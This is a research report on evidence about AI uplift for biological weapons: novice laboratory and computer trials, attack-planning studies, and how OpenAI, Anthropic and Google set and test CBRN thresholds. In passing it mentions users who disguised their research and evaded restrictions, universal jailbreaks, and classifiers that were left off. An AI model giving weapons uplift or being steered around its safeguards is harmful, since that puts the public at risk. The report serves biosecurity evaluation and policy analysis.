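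The Los Alamos team concluded that studies like theirs should focus on describing how people use models, because such studies will rarely be large enough to test for uplift. This is a good reason to record more than passes and failures. But a developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards also has to estimate how much the model helps, and a study of ten people is too small for that.

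The team also recommends choosing a procedure that almost nobody in the control group can complete, which leaves room for a model to improve results. Active Site's core sequence met that condition, but so few people in either group completed it that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Both studies also tracked intermediate steps, although progress on a step is weaker evidence of danger than completing the whole procedure.

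### Newer models and trained biologists

No published wet-lab trial appears to have tested models released in 2026, or how much any model helps trained biologists at the bench. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still relies on the mid-2025 trial for its evidence about novices' laboratory work. It suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis, where a computer-based trial by Scale AI and SecureBio found large gains. The lack of trials with experts may be the more serious gap if *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* is right that help for experts matters more and will come first.

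Some newer evidence is largely unpublished. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks in its internal studies. This is consistent with the Active Site trial, in which some novices succeeded with the internet alone. Without a success rate for a control group, the statement does not show how much the model contributed.

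AISI has published one comparison with a control group, but it tested writing a protocol, not carrying it out. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a dual-use virology procedure as those who used the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer reports this as making success almost five times more likely, which confuses odds with probability. If 30% of the internet group had succeeded (odds of 3 to 7), 4.7 times those odds would mean a success rate of about 67% with models, a little over twice as high. That would still be a large gain, and it fits the Active Site trial, where models helped people start more than they helped them finish.

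### Cost and delay

Running another trial would be affordable. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to Luca Righetti, a co-author who works at METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. He estimates that LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test $0.4 million. Staff were harder to find than money, since the trial took a team of four more than a year. Righetti adds that most of the cost is fixed, so giving participants one more model is easy. That is true if the aim is to test the best available help, but measuring each model separately would require a group for each, and the power calculation shows how quickly the number of participants would grow.

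Delay is a harder problem, because a trial takes much longer than the few days or weeks developers typically have between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Participants gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the end, and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left. The paper appeared almost six months after the last session, and by then developers had released more models.

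Like Ho and Berg, Righetti proposes running large studies about every six months and relying on benchmarks in between. He would also use the trials to check whether benchmark scores predict real performance. Even then, if results took six months to publish, the latest published trial would have ended six to twelve months earlier. Publishing faster, or sharing early results with developers, would therefore help as much as running trials more often.

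The Los Alamos team suggests a compatible approach, using a few large trials to find the exact points where models help or mislead people, then turning those points into quick tests for future models. Both approaches depend on whether the old trial is still relevant to the new model. A model that no longer made errors with DNA sequences, for example, would remove one of the main obstacles participants faced in 2025.

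Righetti's proposal also relies on developers being able to correct a mistake after release. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than expected, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but not on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. Trials with teams of experts will be even harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting these trials now. He also urges developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since recent classifiers for biological and chemical weapons probably took months to develop.

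## Do models help people solve biology problems on a computer?

Models help novices much more clearly with written and coding problems than with laboratory work. In a study published in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, found that access to models roughly quadrupled novices' odds of answering correctly, compared with the internet alone. But studies found little or no benefit when people had to plan a whole biological attack, even though that is also done on a computer.

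### Eight sets of problems

Ten of the 57 novices had backgrounds such as English, film and psychology. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models, so each person served as their own control. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned them to work with or without models, usually on a single coding problem.

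Six of the eight task sets consisted of written questions. They included VCT, LAB-Bench and two tests in VCT's format, one on human pathogens and one on molecular biology. The coding problems came from a virology design exercise and from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which includes tasks in programming laboratory robots and designing DNA fragments. Participants had up to 90 minutes for a VCT question and up to 13 hours for the virology exercise.

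The model group could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare their answers. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it. The control group could search the web but had to avoid AI-generated answers. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out cheating, but most people doing the written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Any cheating would also have narrowed the gap between the groups.

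### What "4.16 times" means

Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The figure is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so

odds ratio = [*p*(model) ÷ (1 − *p*(model))] ÷ [*p*(control) ÷ (1 − *p*(control))].

After adjusting for variability, the team estimated that novices' accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so even with models they got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, or 3.4-fold. The rise is smaller than 4.16-fold because 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The two results agree apart from rounding, since multiplying the initial odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053 by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 0.219 ÷ 1.219 = 18%.

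The relative uplift that corresponds to a given odds ratio depends on the control group's accuracy. If the control group had got half the answers right, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant 81% accuracy with models, a relative uplift of only 1.6.

A single ratio also averages over tasks on which the models' effect varied widely:

| Task | Internet only | With models | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
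|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| Designing DNA fragments (ABC-Bench) | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long virology exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

VCT has the largest ratio in the table but the smallest of the three gains in percentage points. Much of the ratio comes from its all-or-nothing marking. If each question has five independent statements, as assumed earlier, a score of 5.1% corresponds to judging about 55% of statements correctly, barely better than chance, and 27.7% corresponds to about 77%, which gives a ratio of 1.4. The model group still did better on all three tests in this format when Zhang and colleagues instead counted how many changes each answer would need to be correct.

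The virology exercise was the only task set on which the models did not help. Zhang and colleagues think the models had less to add because both groups received the key scientific paper at the start. If they are right, much of the benefit on the other task sets came from finding information. But only about 15 people did the exercise, and the instructions left out a required section by mistake, so the result could easily have another cause.

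### Experts, and the models by themselves

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. They averaged 28% on VCT against the experts' 22%, and 41% against 31% on the human pathogen test. Experts scored higher in molecular biology, with 33% against the novices' 25%.

These comparisons favor the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question, while experts had 15 to 30. The samples are also small. Two novices attempted each of the 60 VCT questions, and if one of each pair had models, the score for novices with models has a standard error of nearly six points, about the same as their lead over the experts. On the 40 human pathogen questions, the standard error is about eight points and the lead is ten. It is safer to conclude that models brought these novices roughly to the experts' level than that models took them past it.

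Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, almost twice the score of novices with model help. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 61%, compared with 42% for assisted novices. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people relied on the models too little, since those who deferred to them more tended to score higher. About half of the participants with models expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and 83% tried to check what a model had told them.

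Checking helps only if the person can recognise the right answer, and these novices often couldn't. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without. Novices could close some of the gap between their scores and those of models alone just by learning when to trust a model, and measured uplift would then rise even if the models stayed the same. The scores of models alone therefore matter for judging misuse.

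Liu and colleagues used ABC-Bench to test AI agents, which are models that can carry out a series of actions such as writing and running code. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. One task concerned the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices scored zero on that task with or without models.

People appeared to improve on what the models could do alone on only one test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects, assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think the back-and-forth between person and model is especially useful on open-ended problems like these. The evidence is thin because there were only 18 questions, and five correct answers would produce the novices' score. A few participants also found some of the questions published online,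 so the team stopped collecting data on this test early.

### Planning an attack

Earlier studies asked people to plan an attack, which is closer to the danger itself but harder to grade. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) was one of the first. Its participants ranged from novices to experts and worked in 15 teams, some with only the internet and others also with a chatbot from 2023. Experts then judged how viable the plans were. Gupta and colleagues report that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly (P = 0.64). The teams used publicly available models, whose refusals sometimes hindered them, so the study could not separate the limits of the models' knowledge from the effect of their safeguards.

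OpenAI reduced that problem in its 2024 study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, by using a research version of GPT-4 with looser safeguards. Graders marked answers from 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students with some training in biology, using ten-point scales for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes this as at most a mild uplift and not a significant one. But if half of the experts had the model, there were only 25 in each group. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is usually considered large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The study is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-4 did not help experts.

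*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) tested whether people could foresee a danger rather than plan an attack. Twelve biologists with graduate training had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released a hypothetical kind of bacterium. A long scientific report on its dangers was about to appear, but neither the participants nor the models had seen it. Ten participants could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web, and two could use only the web. Claude graded the answers out of 100, using a rubric based on the report.

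People with Claude averaged 28.5 and those without it averaged 43.5, but a group of two is too small to support any comparison. Esvelt, a co-author of the report, blames the low scores on false statements by Claude that the biologists accepted, not on refusals. When he questioned the same model himself, trying not to give hints, its summary scored 80. He acknowledges that he may have given some unintentionally. But a smaller Claude model scored only 5 when he questioned it the same way, so his questions alone were not enough to produce a good answer.

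Gupta and colleagues have since tested a newer model, before its release, in a much larger planning study. In the biological part, 45 people planned an attack without the model and then revised their plans with it, another 45 only planned without it, and 49 had it from the start. At least two scientific experts and two security experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. The team counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. No improvement in the biological part met these criteria.

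A real but smaller benefit could have failed to meet that demanding standard. Still, the result carries more weight than those of the earlier studies because it comes from 139 participants. In smaller trials, a few people can decide the outcome. The developer's trial in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) had 20 participants, and even average scores of 6.6 with one model and 0.4 with another did not differ significantly.

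The planning studies suggest that a high score on separate questions does not guarantee a better plan. Benchmark questions have definite answers that a model can often supply directly, but a planner has to decide which questions to ask and combine the answers. Models do help with some open-ended work, such as writing a feasible laboratory protocol, which they made much more likely for non-experts in the AISI comparison described earlier.

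### Why gains at the bench were smaller

Part of the apparent gap between the bench and computer results comes from comparing two different kinds of ratio. Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical bench task about 1.4 times as likely. The comparable figure from the computer study is 3.4 rather than 4.16. If accuracy without models is 5%, the computer study's interval converts to a relative uplift of about 2.4 to 5.3, which slightly overlaps the bench interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Models probably did help more on the computer, but the difference is less certain than it appears from the headline figures.

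A lack of hands-on skill can explain why a bench trial finds no significant benefit from models, but it does not by itself explain a smaller ratio between success rates with and without a model, because it would affect both groups alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of novices can work out what to do without a model and 60% can with one, and that a fifth of those who know what to do can carry it out. The model then raises success from 30% to 60% on paper and from 6% to 12% at the bench. The ratio is 2 in both cases, but the absolute uplift falls from 30 percentage points to 6, which is much harder to detect.

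The results for individual tasks also count against this explanation. The models came closest to providing a significant benefit in growing cells, which depends heavily on technique. They gave no advantage in assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty was choosing the right fragments and materials, which people can do on a computer.

Mistakes in the models' answers are a better explanation for those results. A wrong answer that would lose a mark on a written test can waste days of work at the bench, so the wrong DNA sequences and materials that models recommended in the bench trial probably limited the benefit. A specialist could have spotted many of these errors beforehand. Participants could also have their assembled DNA sequenced within a day, which gave them a chance to correct mistakes, but few in either group succeeded.

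Novices may also fail to ask the right question, which is harder to avoid in the lab than on a benchmark. For a benchmark question, a specialist has already selected the relevant facts, and the user can paste the question into a chatbot. Around 80% of Zhang and colleagues' participants with models asked for direct answers in this way. Someone whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, work out which details matter and describe them. Esvelt's experience suggests that follow-up questions matter too, since his biologists already had the question but mostly accepted the model's first answer.

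Models may have helped novices less at the bench than on the computer because novices questioned them poorly. This explanation has plausible support, but no one has tested it directly at the bench. Poor questioning also held novices back on the computer, where models alone often beat novices who used them, yet the models still helped those novices a lot. It can explain the difference in how much models helped only if the problem was worse at the bench.

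Differences in models and safeguards are the least convincing explanation for the contrast between these two trials. Participants in both used models of the same generation, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The bench participants had the safety classifiers switched off, while most people in the computer study reported little trouble with the safeguards that remained. If safeguards explained the contrast, the bench group should have benefited more. Older models may explain the weak results from RAND and OpenAI, but not those of Gupta and colleagues.

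The time allowed may matter as much as any of these factors. The bench trial lasted eight weeks, which gave people without models a chance to catch up, so some of the models' benefit was that people worked faster. In the computer tasks, people without models hardly improved their scores over the hours allowed. An attacker with months to work may be more like the bench participants than like someone with 90 minutes to answer a question.

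The best explanation on present evidence is that models give wrong answers novices cannot recognise, and that novices do not know how to ask the questions they need to. A bench trial could separate these two causes by adding a third group whose questions an expert rewrites before sending them to the model. If that group did much better than novices writing their own questions, poor questioning would be the main obstacle. Otherwise, researchers could check whether the model gave wrong advice or participants were unable to carry out good advice.

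## How are capability thresholds for biology set?

Developers release models faster than anyone can run trials of them, so they have to choose safeguards before the evidence is complete. They do this by defining in advance which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic each set one threshold at helping people with basic training make known biological weapons, and a higher one at helping skilled people make new ones. Neither company quantifies how much help would cross either threshold, so deciding whether a model has crossed one takes judgement.

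### From threat model to safeguard

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI starts with the outcome it wants to prevent, severe harm, which it defines as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It then looks for plausible routes by which a model could lead to that outcome. OpenAI tracks a route most closely if it can measure a model's progress along it and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that the same people could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.

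In biology, OpenAI's main concern at the lower level is terrorism by non-state actors using known agents. Many of them lack expert knowledge and someone to help with laboratory work, so the threshold describes a model that can provide that knowledge and help.

OpenAI chooses safeguards based on how the harm could happen. If someone might ask a chatbot for dangerous help, OpenAI can train the model to refuse, monitor how people use it, or limit access to people it trusts. If someone might steal the model's weights (the parameters that determine its behaviour), OpenAI needs better security. The company also chooses how to measure whether each safeguard works. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

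Google also works backwards from harm. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as "the minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. For CBRN threats, the concern is a model that helps someone develop, prepare or carry out an attack. Google also sets "alert thresholds" to flag models that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Once a model reaches a critical level, Google prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, to help it decide whether to release the model externally. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels, including one for CBRN, to catch significant but less severe risks.

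This method protects only against routes that someone has thought of and can study. OpenAI has no nuclear threshold, for example, partly because researchers cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings.

### The current wording

In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to "create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" and compares the model's assistance with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

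OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capabilities as ones that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as ones that could open unprecedented routes. In biology, a model reaches the Critical level if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

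The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets the thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

CB-2 covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top universities. With the model, the team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

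| Threshold | Who gets help | To make what | How much help | What the developer plans to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High | People with basic technical training | Known threats | "Meaningful", compared with 2021 tools | Add safeguards against misuse before release, and secure the model |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Known weapons that could cause a catastrophe | "Significant" | Maintain classifiers, access controls and security |
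| OpenAI's Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Novel threats, or regulated ones if the model works alone | Enough to make it possible | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Well-funded, skilled teams | Novel weapons on the scale of COVID-19 | Replaces a world-leading specialist, compared with 2023 models | Extend its CB-1 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers |

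OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 are very similar, although Anthropic also counts help with obtaining and deploying a weapon, while OpenAI mentions only creating one. OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's CB-2 differ more in how the companies plan to respond. OpenAI plans to stop development, at least temporarily, whereas Anthropic plans to apply its existing kinds of protection more widely.

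A Critical rating does not necessarily prevent a model's release. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to approved organisations. The company rated it High in biology but Critical in cybersecurity, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August, so these levels may soon change.

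Anthropic has changed its upper threshold more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes a later wording about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In May 2026 Anthropic replaced that wording with the current test, whether a model can substitute for a specialist, and called the change a clarification. The new wording is more specific but also looks harder to meet, since a model could greatly assist a team of experts without being able to replace a world-leading specialist. Changes like this deserve outside scrutiny because the company that writes the threshold also wants to sell the model.

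### Novices or experts?

Specialists may be able to use an imperfect model before novices can. In the trials described earlier, novices often failed to recognise wrong answers or to ask the right questions. Specialists are better at both and already have the manual skills.

Early tests give this argument some support. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1-preview model was significantly more useful than Google's search engine to trained experts planning a CBRN attack, but that it could not meaningfully help novices. The blog Planned Obsolescence objected that the results did not clearly establish the claim about novices. In OpenAI's earlier study of GPT-4, the experts' accuracy also rose more than the students', although neither gain was convincing.

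Experts may be the greater concern as well as the first one, because they could use a model to make something worse than any known weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases, all involving working scientists, in which its models were used for biology research that could have supported weapons development. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. In the five cases, users had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research.

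Anthropic could not establish that any of these scientists intended harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Scientists probably ask most of the dual-use questions a model receives, so a search for suspicious research would find many scientists even if novices posed the greater danger. The cases are better evidence that trained people use models for sensitive work than that trained people are the main threat.

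The main argument for putting novices first is that people with an undergraduate science degree far outnumber specialists in dangerous pathogens, so they may include more potential attackers even if very few of them want to cause harm. When Anthropic revised its security standard in May 2025, it said its threat model for the lower threshold involved large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model. It thought people were more likely to get this access through a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting around the safeguards, than through theft of the model.

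The formula for expected harm from the start of this report can help compare the two groups. As an invented example, take 100 novice attackers for every specialist, and a model that raises a specialist's chance of success by 5 percentage points and a novice's by 0.1. Then

extra harm from specialists ÷ extra harm from novices = (1 ÷ 100) × (5 ÷ 0.1) × *h* = 0.5*h*,

where *h* is the harm done by a successful specialist divided by the harm done by a successful novice. If both would make the same known weapon, *h* is 1 and the model adds twice as much expected harm through novices. If the specialist would make a new weapon that killed 100 times as many people, the model adds 50 times as much through specialists.

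Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether specialists with a model's help would make something far worse than what already exists, which nobody can test directly. It also depends on motive, since specialists have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice, so a smaller share of them may attempt an attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic set separate thresholds for helping novices with known weapons and helping experts with novel ones. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy, uses a single threshold, which a model reaches if it can help either non-experts with any chemical or biological weapon or experts with the most severe ones.

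OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on the company's legal duties, sorts CBRN capabilities into three tiers. The lowest includes models that provide "minor uplift" or that lower barriers for experts. The next covers models that help novices make known threats, and the highest covers models that help experts make novel ones. None of the tiers clearly covers a model that gives experts major help with known threats.

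Adding a threshold for substantial help to experts with known weapons seems worthwhile, even though developers would find it harder to test. A model that raised experts' success rate from 20% to 40% would double the number of successful attacks among those who tried, although OpenAI could reply that the danger is not net new because such an expert might have succeeded anyway. The 2025 laboratory trial makes such a model easy to imagine, because a specialist would have recognized some of the errors that defeated novices.

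### How much help is significant?

The best estimate from the 2025 trial was that models made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. Anthropic's wording could cover help of that size. OpenAI's is narrower, since a model that "enables" people to make a weapon presumably lets many succeed who would otherwise fail.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives examples of meaningful assistance. They include detailed, accurate information of the kind a person could get from an expert, which a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet and which allows successful troubleshooting. Models that outscore virologists on troubleshooting questions may already fit much of this description. Novices may still fail when they use those models' answers, and it is unclear from the description whether test scores or novices' success should determine if a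 model meets the threshold.

A numerical threshold would avoid some of this ambiguity, but it would be very hard to choose. One could start from the amount of extra harm a developer is willing to accept:

largest acceptable uplift = acceptable extra harm ÷ (number of attempts × harm per success).

If a developer would accept ten expected deaths a year, and there were 100 attempts a year that would each kill 100,000 people if they succeeded, the largest acceptable uplift in each attempt's chance of success would be 10 ÷ (100 × 100,000), or one in a million. No trial could detect a change that small. A developer could instead set a measurable threshold, as Gupta and colleagues did when they required a gain of at least a tenth of the scale used to grade an attack plan. Outsiders can check this kind of threshold, but nobody knows how many additional deaths to expect from a gain of that size.

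The baseline matters as much as the size of the gain. OpenAI compares High capabilities with the tools available in 2021, which prevents small gains from successive models from adding up unnoticed. Anthropic does much the same for CB-2, using the best models of 2023 as the baseline. Trials can approximate the 2021 baseline fairly closely by blocking AI tools for the control group, though they cannot recreate the internet of that year.

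A moving baseline can return when companies decide whether to release a model, because they may take other developers' models into account. Google considers what other public models can already do, reasoning that another equally capable model may add little risk if the existing ones have few safeguards. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, but it must announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when such a comparison plays a major role in a decision.

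These comparisons make sense for each company individually, but if all of them reason this way, each can point to the others, and the total risk can rise without any company accepting responsibility for the increase.

### Acting without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping novices. It had not established that the model had done so. The protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), combined measures against misuse, such as classifiers, with better security against theft.

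This followed from Anthropic's policy, which since October 2024 had required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. If it could not, uncertainty alone was a reason to add safeguards.

Similarly, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company also began putting safeguards in place while it was still investing in laboratory studies of novices.

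Precaution makes sense when the burden of safeguards is much smaller than the harm they might prevent. If the burden were 1% of that harm, and the safeguards worked perfectly, they would be worth having whenever the chance that they were needed exceeded 1%. Waiting for a trial might not have helped much. The 2025 laboratory trial began a month after Claude Opus 4 came out, and its result was too uncertain for a developer to rule out that a model had reached the threshold.

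As models improve, it gets harder to rule out that they have crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic (2026) said this in February 2026 about its threshold for automating AI research, and added that the assessment required more subjective judgement than it would like. Biology tests that nearly every model passes create the same problem. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card, reports that by 2026 the company considered Claude Mythos Preview to have likely crossed CB-1. Once a developer treats all its leading models as having crossed a threshold, that threshold no longer helps it choose between them, and the quality of the safeguards matters more.

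*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, criticises OpenAI for saying little about how confident it must be that its safeguards work. Without that standard, the author argues, the framework is not much of a commitment. This seems a fair objection to any policy that requires safeguards on weak evidence of danger but then accepts equally weak evidence that they work.

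Precaution is also more disruptive at the higher thresholds. If OpenAI could not rule out Critical biological capability, its framework would call for a halt to development, so the company has a strong reason to demand better evidence first. It has nevertheless applied the precautionary standard to a Critical level at least once, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. It is not yet clear whether OpenAI would do the same in biology.

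### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic changed what its capability thresholds commit it to. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, from 2023, included a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

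The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.

The biological thresholds remain, but Anthropic no longer attaches a fixed list of controls to each future level. It recommends that developers "make a strong argument" that their models will not make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its models' abilities, their safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk.

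Crossing CB-1 or CB-2 does not by itself commit Anthropic to a pause. Its remaining commitments to delay apply only to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research, and only under certain conditions, such as when it has a significant lead over competitors. For other cases, Anthropic makes a much weaker promise to strongly consider pausing.

The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new design depends on flexibility. The objection has force because a company can stretch an argument more easily than it can ignore a written limit, especially when it judges the argument itself.

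A Risk Report can reveal problems that a capability test would miss. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the gap lasted 11 months and that the company downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. Testing whether the model could help a novice would not have uncovered the gap. But the disclosure came months after the gap began, so regular reports can't replace checking safeguards as they operate.

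Other developers are also relying more on written arguments. Google already uses safety cases for models at its critical levels, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced them too. Safety cases can take more evidence into account than a simple threshold can, but their value depends on who judges them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds that Google relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

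### What the law requires

Some of these policies now have a legal counterpart. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to document how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and its Code of Practice describes how developers can assess and reduce that risk. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

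OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements. Under the framework, OpenAI assesses each covered model against risk tiers, records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and does not release the model if the risk is too high. OpenAI also reports certain safety incidents to the authorities.

The framework covers less severe harms than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas OpenAI's policy concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet the upper two CBRN tiers repeat the policy's wording for High and Critical almost exactly. OpenAI evidently thought the biological thresholds it had already chosen were enough to meet its legal duties.

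Companies have considerable freedom to decide who counts as a novice, what help is meaningful and how much remaining risk to accept. Two developers could each follow their own published framework and reach different verdicts on equally capable models. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents, so the thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* need not match those it uses for legal compliance.

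The laws give companies this freedom partly because developers' voluntary frameworks, according to GovAI, served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic argues for going further by having third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence so that developers do not compete by choosing the weakest standard.

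## How do developers check whether a threshold has been crossed, and who checks them?

Developers mostly test their own models and decide for themselves what the results mean. Anthropic explains how it does this in system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. One example is its card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026 but did not release to the general public. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons.

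### How Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview

For the tests with human participants, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. Because these tests took a long time, the company ran them on an earlier version and relied on automated tests to show that the finished model had similar abilities. For the automated tests, it reported the highest score that any version achieved, which is sensible when underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

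More than a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, worked with the model on scenarios for an event far worse than COVID-19. They rated the model's uplift from 0 to 4 and the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3. An uplift of 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 meant it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights like those a world-leading expert might provide. Anthropic treated a median of 2 as a sign of CB-1 capability. For CB-2, it looked for a score of 4 from at least a third of the experts and no fewer than three.

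The median score was 2. Two biology experts gave the model a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. The experts said it could condense weeks of reading across several fields into one session, but that it was overconfident and tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones. Several thought it helped most in the areas the user knew least about. One of them cautioned that it might only seem that way because people find it hard to spot errors outside their own field, as the novices in the laboratory trial did.

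Anthropic also ran a trial with a control group. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published virology procedure. Anthropic scored each protocol out of 96 points and checked 18 places where a mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Spread over | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
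|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 days | 5.6 |
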